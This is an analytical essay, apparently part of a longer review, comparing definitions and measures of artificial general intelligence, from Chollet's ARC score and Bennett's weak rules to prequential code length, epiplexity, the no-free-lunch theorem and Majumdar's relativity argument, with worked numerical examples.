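*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) builds on Wang's idea but sets a more concrete target, defining AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system would have to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and decide when to stop exploring and use what it knows. This is a demanding standard, since most people have general intelligence but have never designed an experiment.

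Bennett calls one system more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some others. He intends this definition to cover efficiency with both data and energy. But two systems can't be ranked this way if each can do something the other can't, which will usually be true of a person and a machine.

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that a learner adapts well by favouring weak rules, which constrain as little as possible while still accounting for what it has seen. Solomonoff induction and AIXI favour short programs instead. He explains weakness using chess. Someone could describe chess by listing particular games, but each entry would apply to only one game. The actual rules are much weaker because each applies in every game, and a person who has grasped them can play games that nobody has played before.

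Suppose a beginner watches a few chess games in which bishops always move diagonally and never more than three squares. "Bishops move diagonally" and "bishops move diagonally, up to three squares" both fit those games. The first rule is weaker, because it allows more games, and it is correct. A rule can also be too weak. "Bishops move anywhere" fails once the beginner sees a player take back an illegal bishop move.

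In English, the better rule here is also the shorter one. But in a language with a short word for "diagonally, up to three squares" and only a long phrase for "diagonally", the worse rule would be shorter, although each rule would still allow the same games as before. Bennett's main argument is that a rule's length depends on how it is written, while how well it generalises depends on what it permits. He thinks favouring simple rules often works anyway because a system with a limited vocabulary, under pressure to predict well, will end up using its short expressions for weak rules.

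Bennett offers a proof that maximising weakness maximises intelligence within his framework. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the weakest rule improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over choosing the simplest. These differences are large, but binary arithmetic is a very small domain. Bennett acknowledges that finding the weakest rules takes a lot of computation, and suggests making it manageable by building in assumptions about a particular domain, such as the tasks people undertake.

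Weakness also seems less objective than he hopes. To say how much a rule permits, someone has to decide what counts as one possibility. That choice doesn't affect which rule is weaker when one permits everything the other does and more, as with the bishops. But when each rule permits something the other forbids, splitting one possibility into ten can change which is weaker. Counting possibilities also treats them all as equally likely, which is itself a prior.

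Bennett groups Chollet with Legg and Hutter as people who equate simplicity with generality, which isn't quite fair to Chollet. He measures things by program length, but in his example of the points on a line the shortest rule fails, and his formula gives no credit for tasks that the shortest rule solves.

### Can anyone calculate the score?

Chollet's score is incomputable for the same reason that universal intelligence is, and it also depends on the choice of reference machine. In the example, a 300-bit translator between two machines would be a third as long as the 900-bit solution.

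Measuring generalisation difficulty matters less when evaluators compare two systems on one task. The fast and slow learners had the same priors and faced the same generalisation difficulty, so their ranking depended only on their experience, which an evaluator could estimate roughly by counting lessons. Generalisation difficulty becomes essential when evaluators combine many tasks into one score, because it determines how much each task counts. Chollet hoped to estimate it from how well people do on each puzzle, but he acknowledged that ARC did not measure it.

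Even if everyone could calculate the score, the definition would still leave something out. Suppose an astronomer studies the orbits of five planets, finds the simplest law that fits them, and correctly predicts the orbit of a sixth. The simplest answer to the training problem also passes the test, so the generalisation difficulty is zero and the discovery adds nothing to the score. Chollet holds that such a task contains no real novelty. But the simplest law may take centuries to find, and finding it looks like a clear case of intelligence.

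### Counting what a system already knew

Chollet says that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical, so he prefers to compare systems that start with similar priors. This still requires a list of what people know at birth, which he concedes psychologists have not settled. He also wants to treat knowledge differently from assumptions about how to learn. Knowing that objects persist gives a system a head start, but a good learning strategy is part of the intelligence he is trying to measure. He admits that the boundary between the two is partly subjective.

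The score also depends on when the evaluator starts counting. The slow learner scored 0.1 because the evaluator counted from its first lesson. An evaluator who started after training would give it zero, because it would already contain the whole solution. The same issue arises for language models, which train on vast amounts of text. An evaluator who starts from the untrained network has to count the relevant parts of that text as experience, perhaps many times over if the network learns slowly, whereas one who starts from the finished model counts the result of training as priors and counts each bit only once.

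Using new puzzles doesn't entirely remove the effect of prior practice, because a model may have had a great deal of relevant practice without having seen a particular puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's contest, found that the leading models' reasoning still depended on how well their knowledge covered the problem, which created new forms of benchmark contamination.

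### Choosing human tasks, and caring about skill

Chollet accepts that the human scope is a choice. He thinks every measure of intelligence needs a scope, and that human tasks are the only ones people can currently assess meaningfully. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person will do better than an unfit one at most sports, but neither could survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but when they are asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule of always going to the farthest point.

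The values ω make the choice of scope explicit, so critics can see what they disagree with. But a machine gets no credit for learning something that no person could learn or would care about, so anyone who wants AI mainly to do what people cannot will want a different scope.

Employers and regulators may care little about how efficiently a system learns, whatever the range of tasks, just as a hospital needn't care how its X-ray software learned. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when people only want the system to do a task exactly as specified. ARC Prize likewise calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence.

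Efficiency in learning matters when a system's tasks will change, because nobody can test it on tasks that don't exist yet. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition only as a useful guide for research and doesn't claim that it captures the whole notion. For an employer, it is more pressing to know whether a system that learns puzzles quickly will also learn bookkeeping quickly. In 2019 Chollet listed this uncertainty among ARC's weaknesses, because nobody had yet established that a high score predicted success at anything else.

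## Efficient induction of models as a precise target

Chollet's formula doesn't count computing power, and it doesn't reward the astronomer's discovery of a simple law. A measure based on prediction could account for both. Under this proposal, machine learning should aim for efficient model induction, which means finding good predictive models of unfamiliar data or environments with little data and computation. A model here is anything that gives probabilities for what will come next, such as a law of planetary motion, a short program or a neural network. The astronomer who predicts the sixth planet's orbit does well by this standard, and does better the fewer observations and calculations it took to find the law.

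Case and Danger point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) that computer scientists use "induction" to mean finding the most likely theory behind some data, which philosophers call abduction. The proposal uses "induction" in the computer scientists' sense. The word can mislead because philosophers use it for the inference that what has always happened will happen again, and mathematicians use it for a method of proof.

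### Where the parts come from

Nobody seems to have set out this whole target under one name, but several people have proposed large parts of it. Ying, Collins and colleagues, including Chollet, come closest in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025). They argue that people adapt quickly because they are good at what the paper calls "world model induction", which is building and revising internal representations ("world models") of an environment's objects, rules and causes. For example, someone who moves to a new city has to learn a new map but already understands how physical objects behave, which makes the map much easier to learn.

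Ying and colleagues want to test machines on unfamiliar games and measure how many attempts they need. This measures efficiency with data but not with computation, so a machine that simulated a billion possible games between moves could score as well as one that worked out the rules in a second. *Tycho* (2026) puts part of their programme into practice on ARC-AGI-3. Its system has to decide when a better model is worth the extra actions needed to explore and build it.

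Other researchers have paid more attention to computation. Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* proposes combining his theory of prediction with heuristic programming, which uses rules of thumb to make a search manageable. Özkural's *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence* (2018) lists requirements for general AI that include a sound principle of induction, a practical approximation to it and the ability to build on earlier learning. It also requires separate modules for different tasks, but this is one way to build the machine and doesn't belong in a definition of the goal. Bennett thinks the bottlenecks in AI are now data efficiency and energy efficiency.

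Case and Danger report results for AlexNot, a program with no neural network that looks for short programs that explain the two to six examples in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. It solved only 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, but it used about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035.

Put together, these parts give the following values for Mitchell's T, P and E:

- T is predicting streams of data, or the behaviour of environments, that are new to both the learner and its developers.
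- P is the total number of bits the learner needs to encode what it observes, starting from the first item and staying within a stated limit on computation.
- E is what the learner observes during the test, together with whatever it knew beforehand.

P already accounts for the data used during the test, because a learner that needs many items to find the pattern predicts those items badly. Testers need to account for prior knowledge separately. They could start every learner with similar knowledge, as Chollet recommends, or add the length of each learner's own program to its total.

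A goal also needs a required level of performance. One option is to have people bet on the same streams and require that the machine need no more bits than they do.

### Bits for the model and bits for the data

A model can fit data perfectly by memorising it, so a good measure has to take account of the model's size. The minimum description length principle does this by adding the bits needed to write down the model to the bits needed to encode the data with its help. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard formula:

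L(x) = min over H of [ L(H) − log₂ P(x | H) ]

Here x is the data, H is a candidate model, L(H) is the model's length in bits, and P(x | H) is the probability of the data under the model. The best model has the smallest total.

Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Encoding the results takes 1,000 bits with a model that treats the coin as fair, but only 469 with a model that gives heads a probability of 90%. If stating the bias takes 7 extra bits, the second model's total is 476, which is still less than half the first's. A third model could list every result. It would take 1,000 bits to write down and leave nothing to encode, so its total would be no better than the fair-coin model's.

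With only ten tosses, nine of them heads, the biased model needs 7 + 4.7 = 11.7 bits and the fair one needs 10, so ten tosses are too few to justify the more complicated model. The principle therefore allows more complex models as evidence accumulates, without a separate rule against memorising. *MADIL* (2025) applies it to ARC by searching for the model of a puzzle that compresses the example grids the most.

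As with Kolmogorov complexity, these lengths depend on the language, and also on what the reader already has. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* points out that the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to specify the whole play for someone who has memorised it. Testers therefore have to fix the language and say which libraries and files the descriptions can refer to.

### Counting from the first bit

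The two-part formula evaluates a finished model, but it doesn't show how much data the learner needed to find it. Prequential code length does. The learner predicts each item before seeing it, and then updates its model. As in compression, each item costs −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the learner gave it. The total is

L = − Σ log₂ P(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

where x_t is the item at step t, and the sum runs from the first item to the last.

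Consider the eight-bit stream 01010101. A quick learner gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 twice, then 0.9 six times. A slow learner gives it 1/2 six times, then 0.9 twice. A prediction of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a correct prediction at 0.9 costs 0.152 bits, so the totals are

Quick learner: 2 × 1 + 6 × 0.152 = 2.91 bits

Slow learner: 6 × 1 + 2 × 0.152 = 6.30 bits

A learner that never noticed the pattern would need 8 bits. The quick and slow learners are equally accurate by the end, so only the total number of bits shows that one learned faster.

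This method also avoids writing down the model. A receiver with an identical copy of the untrained learner can decode the first item, train on it, decode the second, and so on, rebuilding the model along the way. This is useful for neural networks because, as Finzi and colleagues point out, the space needed to store all the weights of a large network trained on little data can greatly overstate how much information the network has learned.

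Adding up the code lengths also deals with an objection in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. One student may learn quickly at first and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes, so it is unclear which learns more efficiently. Prequential code length ranks the learners on a stream of fixed length, but the ranking can reverse at a different length. Suppose a third learner gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 for the first six bits and 0.99 after that. After eight bits its code length is 6.03 bits, more than twice the quick learner's. If the pattern continues for 100 bits, the third learner's total is 7.36 bits and the quick learner's is 16.90. A well-posed goal therefore has to specify the stream length.

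Prior knowledge can distort the total too. A program written to predict 01010101 could give every bit a probability of 0.9 from the start and need only 1.22 bits, without learning anything. If it made the same predictions on 00110011, it would be wrong four times, at 3.32 bits each, and would need 13.90 bits, more than it would need by guessing. Testing on many unfamiliar streams therefore detects a learner with one answer built in, but not one whose developers gave it useful knowledge about the whole set.

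### Charging for computation

Prequential code length doesn't show how much computation the learner used. A learner with unlimited time could find a short explanation by trying every short program, which takes little ingenuity. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure of complexity that includes a penalty for running time:

Kt(x) = min over p of [ |p| + log₂ t(p) ]

Here p is a program that prints x, |p| is its length in bits, and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time raises the score by one, as does adding one bit to the program. A 100-bit program that takes 2⁶⁰ steps scores 160, while a 130-bit program that takes 2¹⁰ steps scores 140, so the longer but faster program is preferable.

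Taking the logarithm of the running time makes Levin's penalty reflect the work of finding the program as well as running it. A blind search for a program of length |p| may have to try about 2^|p| programs. If each attempt takes t steps, the search takes about 2^|p| × t steps, and the logarithm of that number is Levin's penalty, |p| + log₂ t.

But because Levin complexity uses the logarithm of running time, it can be low even when the search for an explanation is infeasible. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a secret number, called a seed, into a long stream that looks random. With a 128-bit seed, a million-bit stream might have a Levin complexity below a thousand bits, which suggests it is easy to explain. But a learner without the seed might have to try 2¹²⁸ seeds, which no computer could do.

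Finzi and colleagues instead set a hard time limit on the models they consider. Choosing a limit rather than a penalty can change which learner wins. Suppose the quick learner took 1,024 steps to process the eight-bit stream and the slow one took 64. Adding the base-2 logarithm of the steps to their totals gives 12.91 for the quick learner and 12.30 for the slow one, so the slow learner wins. With no penalty and a limit of 2,000 steps, the quick learner wins, but it can't finish if the limit is 500.

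A hard time limit seems better for a research goal than a penalty on time, because testers can repeat the comparison at several limits and publish all the results. A single penalty builds an exchange rate between time and data into one number, and theory offers little guidance about the right rate. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* studies the best possible use of data when computation is unlimited and does not cover the trade-off between data and time.

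### What a limited learner can find in data

Limits on computation also change how much there is to learn from data. Finzi and colleagues measure this with "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity. They consider every program that can model a source of data within a time limit T, and choose the program P* that gives the shortest two-part description on average. They then separate the two parts:

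S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

X is the data the source produces. S_T is the epiplexity of X, the amount of structure that a learner with this time limit can use. H_T is the time-bounded entropy of X, the amount of information that still looks random to such a learner.

A source that produces either 010101… or 101010…, with equal probability, has low entropy and low epiplexity. A short program describes the pattern, and one more bit specifies the first digit. Fair coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because every outcome has to be recorded and there is no pattern to learn. A learner with limited compute and no access to the seed can't distinguish a good pseudorandom stream from coin tosses, even though a short program generated the stream.

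Simple rules can also produce data with a lot of structure. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its network stores megabytes of information about the game, but has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program could recreate it by running the same training. A learner with limited time benefits from storing what it has worked out, though one with unlimited time could rely on the rules alone.

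Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the difference using cellular automata, rows of cells that switch on or off according to the states of their neighbours. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. The models learned the pattern almost immediately with one rule, made no progress with another, and kept improving with a third as they used more computation. The three rules are about equally simple to write down, but only the third produced data with high epiplexity.

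The order of the data can also affect what models learn. In another experiment, models learned from chess games in which either the moves or the final board came first. Predicting the moves from the final board was harder, but models with enough computation learned more structure that way.

The same researchers roughly estimate epiplexity by adding up how many more bits each item takes to encode during training than with the finished model. On the stream 01010101, this gives 1.70 bits for the quick learner and 5.09 for the slow one, because the slow learner took longer to reach the same predictions. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by tuning the training to make the total description as short as possible, and they acknowledge that the estimate is not rigorous. A large excess would suggest rich structure to someone comparing datasets, but inefficiency to someone comparing learners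 on the same dataset.

Epiplexity therefore measures data and does not rank learners. It could still help testers avoid streams that contain nothing to learn, but they would have to consider what the learners already know. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse once a learner has the simulator's code.

### Predicting rain without taking an umbrella

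*On the universal definition of intelligence* argues that intelligence can't consist of prediction alone, using the example of two people who both correctly predict rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If prediction were enough, a weather forecasting system would be intelligent. The paper's definition adds the ability to benefit from predictions.

A good objection to treating efficient model induction as a complete definition of AGI is that even a model that predicts the result of every possible action doesn't determine which result to aim for. For example, a machine that foresaw every missed deadline but never rescheduled a meeting would be a poor office manager. The objection is weaker against efficient induction as a goal for machine learning, because many planners could use the same good model to pursue different goals. Researchers would still have to build and test the planner.

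Measurement is also harder when a learner can act, because its actions affect what it observes. A robot could keep its code length low by staring at a blank wall and correctly predicting that nothing would change, so testers can't rely only on observations the learner chose. AutumnBench, one of the tests that Ying and colleagues describe, avoids this problem by letting a system explore a small world freely and then giving it set tasks, such as filling in missing frames or spotting an event that breaks the rules. A system that avoided surprises while exploring would do badly on these tasks.

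Some systems might also adapt well without building a world model. Ying and colleagues doubt that such systems could match people's efficiency, but consider the question open. If one did match it, a test for an explicit model would miss its ability, but a test of its predictions might detect it.

### Negarestani's objection

In an essay published by Glass Bead, the philosopher Reza Negarestani rejects the idea that general intelligence is induction and that prediction is compression. He starts from David Hume's problem of induction. Unlike a deductive argument, an argument from past observations to future ones goes beyond what its premises contain, so it can't guarantee that its conclusion is true. Claiming only that the conclusion is probable doesn't help, because we would still need a reason to expect past frequencies to continue.

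Negarestani divides the problem into three parts. An inductive mind has to trust its records of the past and assume that the laws it has found will continue to hold. If it uses only induction, it must also find a non-arbitrary description of itself and the world. Negarestani argues that turning Occam's razor into a formula does not solve these problems, because simplicity is a practical tool whose meaning depends on the theory in which people use it. The formula also creates new difficulties with arbitrary choices and computing resources.

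Efficient model induction can withstand much of this criticism because using it as a target doesn't require a justification of induction. Code length measures how well a learner predicted a particular stream, whether or not there was reason to expect it to succeed. A time limit addresses the complaint about computing resources. The complaint about arbitrariness remains, since someone still has to choose the streams and the language in which to write the models.

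Negarestani's claim that induction can't replace every other way of acquiring knowledge is a bigger problem for the proposal. Deduction can help a limited learner predict, since working out the consequences of a rule may be the only practical way to know what comes next. Testers could include streams where this is true, but good predictions don't show that a learner understands why they are right.

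Suppose a stream consists of boards from the domino puzzle, each missing two squares and followed by a statement of whether dominoes can cover the rest. After enough examples, a learner might notice that the answer is "no" when the missing squares have the same colour and "yes" when they don't. This rule works for every such board, so the learner would predict as well as a mathematician who had proved it. Code length can't distinguish the two, so anyone who thinks that proof matters to general intelligence would have to require one separately.

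### Choosing the streams

There are 256 possible eight-bit streams. If all are equally likely, no learner can average fewer than 8 bits per stream, so the quick learner must use extra bits on other streams to make up for those it saves on 01010101. Someone can defeat any computable learner completely by working out, at each step, which bit the learner gives the higher probability and supplying the other one. The learner then needs at least one bit for every item, although a program that copies the learner's calculations could predict the stream perfectly.

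Without further assumptions, past experience can't determine which streams to use. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* shows that the no-free-lunch argument applies again when a learner uses old problems to decide how to approach new ones. If every possible next problem is equally likely, the old problems provide no information about the next one.

The claim that one system is better at finding models of "new data" is therefore incomplete. A learner might find patterns in birdsong very well but do poorly with bank records. Epiplexity could show that both contain a lot to learn, but not how much weight to give each. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task.

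Ying and colleagues explicitly choose varied games that ordinary people can learn easily, and a process that keeps producing new ones, since a game stops being unfamiliar once systems have practised it. That choice is sensible for comparing machines with people, but a physicist who wants a machine to find patterns in particle collisions that no person would find intuitive would need a different set of tasks.

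## Whether generality can be defined without choosing the tasks

A definition of generality can avoid deciding how much birdsong should count compared with bank records by treating every possible problem equally. By the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, all learners then predict unseen examples equally well on average. For problems with yes-or-no answers, that average is 50% correct, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*.

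For example, suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, A, B and C, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. A learner is given the answers for A and B and has to predict the answer for C. If both answers are 1, only two rules still fit, 111 and 110, and they disagree about C. A learner that predicts the pattern will continue is right under the first rule, and one that predicts it will break is right under the second. The same thing happens with the other three pairs of answers, so any learner is right under exactly four of the eight rules.

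The average gives all eight rules the same weight, which assumes that the answers for A and B carry no information about C, as with three fair coin tosses. If instead the two constant rules, 000 and 111, each have weight 1/4 and the other six each have weight 1/12, the learner that expects patterns to continue is right under both constant rules and under two of the four rules in which A and B differ. Its accuracy is 1/4 + 1/4 + 2/12 = 2/3, while the learner that expects patterns to break gets only 1/3.

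Another version of the theorem, which involves no average, is that for every learner there is some problem on which it does badly and a different learner does perfectly. This holds whatever the world is like, but it doesn't mean anyone will ever encounter that problem.

### Random rules and real ones

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the equal weighting makes the theorem irrelevant to practical machine learning, because most possible problems are noise. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have about a million combinations, so a rule that gives a yes-or-no answer for each one is a list of about a million bits. At most one list in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. An average over all rules is therefore almost entirely an average over random lists, from which nobody could learn anything.

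Unlike random data, real data often have correct answers that can be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the answers in several tables of data and two standard collections of small photographs. The compressed answers usually took far less space than a plain list, even counting the size of the networks. Random answers would be extraordinarily unlikely to compress this well.

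They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, including in data the networks were not designed for. In one experiment, they took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels had no special connection. In another, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which a short formula produces. The probability GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially as the formula needed to produce it grew longer. Even untrained versions of GPT-2, with random settings, were more likely to produce simple, repetitive sequences.

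These results weaken Goldfeder and colleagues' argument, based on the theorem, that AI must specialise. A system that tries many specialists and keeps the best is itself a single learner, and Goldblum and colleagues calculate that this can work on a large scale. If such a system chose among 100 million models using 20,000 test examples, the chosen model's accuracy on new examples would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its test result.

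Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input and so miss some simple rules. The datasets are also ones that people chose to collect, presumably because they expected to find something predictable in them. The datasets show that many problems people care about share enough structure to make broadly useful learners possible, but they are weaker evidence about problems nobody has yet thought of studying.

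It also doesn't follow that a definition of AGI should weight tasks by simplicity. A learner can start with a somewhat wrong prior because data can correct it. If its prior favours the wrong rule by 32 to 1, five observations that are each twice as likely under the right rule bring the odds back to even. But if an evaluator gives bookkeeping 32 times too little weight, no number of test results will reveal the mistake. Simplicity also depends on the choice of reference machine.

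### The Relativity of AGI

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no definition can avoid the choice. In Majumdar's framework, a system is an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. These are nearly the same parts that a well-posed goal needs. The system must then satisfy nine axioms:

- Breadth: it reaches the pass mark on most tasks, weighted by the distribution.
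- Adaptivity: it reaches a pass mark on most new tasks after limited practice.
- Transfer: practice on some tasks raises its average on others.
- Compositionality: if it can do two tasks separately, it can usually do them combined, without an explosion in the resources it needs.
- Robustness: permitted changes to a task, such as rewording it, rarely lower its score by much.
- Autonomy: it can pursue goals that people state in general terms.
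- Tool use: access to tools raises its average score.
- Calibration: its confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Constraint adherence: it rarely breaks the rules it is under.

All nine axioms are compulsory, so a system that got full marks on everything without tools would be disqualified. It would fail the tool-use axiom because tools couldn't raise its score.

Majumdar's central theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. The proof takes two tasks on which a system gets different scores, puts all the weight on one or the other, and sets the pass marks between the two scores. The argument only requires the system to have uneven abilities. The proof leaves some axioms unchecked, and a distribution with one task barely tests generality, but the basic point is sound. A more realistic example is the system that scored 55% when office work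 carried half the weight and 48% when it carried less.

A related theorem states that a system's lowest average score, over all possible weightings of a finite list of tasks, is its score on its worst task. Majumdar concludes that no definition can be independent of the distribution over tasks, but the proof doesn't rule out a system that passes every task on the list, and such a system would pass under every weighting. A definition can therefore do without weights by requiring success on every task, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they require 100%, though it still needs a list of tasks.

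Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI. The proof moves some of the weight onto a task that the system fails. Suppose the breadth axiom tolerates failure on 5% of tasks and a system passes everything in the original distribution. More than 5% of the weight would have to move to a task it fails before it violated the axiom. If the system already failed 4.9% of tasks, moving 0.2% of the weight would be enough. So the proof shows fragility only near the threshold, and any pass mark is fragile there.

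The theorem against universal robustness has a more basic flaw. Its proof works only if the robustness axiom allows no failures. If the axiom allows failures on 5% of tasks, a system still satisfies it when rewording damages its performance on 1%. A theorem about transfer is correct, but Majumdar seems to misread it. It limits the gap between a system's average on practice tasks and its average on new tasks from the same distribution, and the limit is tighter when the system retains less information about the practice tasks. The formula therefore implies that practice results are more reliable evidence when the system retains little, but Majumdar concludes that they are unreliable in that case.

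Majumdar calls the last major result, that no program can certify AGI, the most decisive. It relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. If some programs have a given property of this kind and others don't, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever. But Majumdar applies the theorem to systems with a fixed budget, which must stop when it runs out. If the list of tasks is finite, a tester can run the system on each one.

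With an infinite set of tasks, the tester can take a random sample. A system that fails 20 of 1,000 randomly drawn tasks almost certainly has a true failure rate below 5%. This isn't proof, but engineers accept this kind of evidence for bridges and medicines. Sampling also undermines Majumdar's conclusion that self-improving AI is ill-posed if it relies on a system certifying its own generality. The system could test its successor on a sample of tasks, as human developers do, without needing a procedure that is never wrong about any possible program.

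Majumdar is therefore right that a claim about AGI needs a stated set of tasks, but the theorems don't show that AGI is unusually fragile or impossible to verify. Majumdar also calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive category errors. That is a fair complaint about a forecast that names no tasks, but naming them fixes the problem.

### LeCun and Hassabis on whether people are general

Many definitions appear to avoid choosing tasks by using human intelligence as the standard, on the assumption that it is general. LeCun rejected that assumption in December 2025 on *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said, arguing that the term is meant to describe human intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to us.

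Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes Hassabis conceding that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from. But he argues that a general system's architecture is in theory "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and he thinks human brains and today's large AI models both come close to this.

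Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people are neither general in Hassabis's sense nor universal in Legg and Hutter's.

Neither argument distinguishes people from other systems very well. Given enough time and memory, a home computer from 1985 could run any program, including one that learned by trying every possible explanation, so it would also be general by Hassabis's theoretical standard. The counting argument instead makes every finite system narrow. Almost all possible rules with 20 yes-or-no inputs are random lists that no machine can learn except by memorising them, so a person's failure to learn them is not evidence about people in particular.

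Chess is better evidence for LeCun, since it has simple rules and machines play it far better than people. He says this is because people can't hold enough in memory to search through many possible lines of play. Hassabis replied that it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. His reply changed the task from playing a game to inventing one. Each of them had picked a task that supports his own view of how general human intelligence is.

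Part of their disagreement can be tested experimentally. If people are specialised in what mattered to their ancestors, they should need much more practice than a good general learner on structured tasks unlike any their ancestors faced. Researchers could test this on many such tasks, but they would first have to agree on which to include.

A definition that lists faculties instead of tasks still requires someone to choose tasks. In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that AI systems need to learn models of the world from their senses, remember, plan and reason. But to test whether a system can plan, someone has to choose what it will plan, and the result may depend on that choice, since the same system might plan chess endgames well and weddings badly.

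### How the definitions pick their tasks

The main definitions of AGI all favour some tasks over others, though they choose them on different grounds.

| Basis for choosing | Definition or test | A task that counts | A task that counts for little or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human psychometrics | Hendrycks and colleagues | Sorting cards by a rule that keeps changing | Repairing a boiler |
| Pay | OpenAI's charter | Bookkeeping | Looking after one's own parents |
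| Program length | Legg and Hutter | A guessing game that a very short program can run | Managing a hospital |
| Basic human knowledge | Chollet's ARC puzzles | Finding the rule behind coloured grids | Translating a contract |
| Importance | The abstract of Goldfeder and colleagues' paper | Any important job that people do | Whistling |

Each of these choices suits a particular purpose, so none is arbitrary. Pay is relevant to predicting unemployment, and basic human knowledge suits Chollet's comparisons between people and machines, even though solving coloured-grid puzzles has little practical value.

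Even program length, which looks like the most neutral basis for weighting tasks because it doesn't refer to people, depends on the choice of reference machine. It gives a hospital manager's job a tiny weight merely because a program that simulated a hospital would be long, and a different machine could change that. The importance criterion most explicitly involves a judgement, though it doesn't specify whose.

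### A theory of tasks

Even after evaluators choose a set of tasks, they can test only a few of them, so they need a way to tell what success on those few implies about the rest. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, compare AI with aeronautics. Engineers designing an aircraft to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic in eight hours can vary the wind speed or runway length in a simulation and understand what the change means. AI researchers have no comparable way to vary a task. They can't say how different a board game is from a question-answering test, or which features make one harder than the other.

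Thórisson and colleagues think a shared set of tests can't work for long, because different systems have different abilities, the tests would become obsolete, and developers would build specialized systems to pass them. They want a theory of how tasks relate to one another, so that researchers could compare two systems that had taken different tests. The theory should let researchers compare tasks, describe them at different levels of abstraction, estimate the time and energy they need, measure features such as how much of the environment is visible, split tasks into parts, and construct new ones.

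One theory of physical tasks, proposed in outline, defines a world by its variables, the values each can take, a starting state, laws that turn one state into the next, and relations that always hold. A task specifies states to bring about or avoid. One measure of its difficulty is the fraction of all possible action sequences that succeed, which equals the chance of success when acting at random. If 4% of sequences complete one task and 10% complete the next, the chance of completing both in a row at random is 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4%. Researchers could estimate the difficulty of a long task this way from the shorter tasks that make it up.

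Difficulty for a random performer is a poor guide to difficulty for anyone else. A random guess has a one in 10,000 chance of opening a four-digit lock even if the code is written on the door, but a person who can read would open that lock easily. Thórisson and colleagues would also measure the information available to the performer, which should help with this case. But predicting which clues a performer can use would require a theory of the performer, which Thórisson and colleagues deliberately leave out.

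A complete theory of tasks could show whether skill at puzzles should carry over to bookkeeping, but it couldn't determine how much bookkeeping matters. Similarly, aerodynamics can predict how an aircraft will handle a crosswind but can't determine which routes an airline should fly.

### Separating the facts from the values

Some of the dispute over weights would disappear if abilities were as strongly correlated in machines as they are in people, because the same systems would rank highest under almost any reasonable weighting. Researchers can measure this correlation by testing many systems on many tasks. Early evidence suggests it is weaker in machines. GPT-5, for example, received full marks in mathematics but zero for memory storage.

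Researchers can also find out how often different tasks arise in offices, laboratories or homes, but a task's frequency doesn't determine its importance. For example, weighting tasks by frequency would make brushing teeth count far more than performing surgery.

Evaluators can at least show how much a verdict depends on the weights. Suppose they have these scores for three systems:

| System | Office work | Puzzles | Predicting new data |
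|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 90 | 40 | 55 |

A scores higher than B in every category, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. Whether A ranks above C depends on how much office work counts. If the other two categories share the remaining weight equally, C ranks above A only when office work gets more than about 64% of the total weight. An employer might reasonably give it that much, while a laboratory looking for new scientific laws would not, so the two could choose different systems even if they agreed on every score in the table.

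## How efficient induction can be measured

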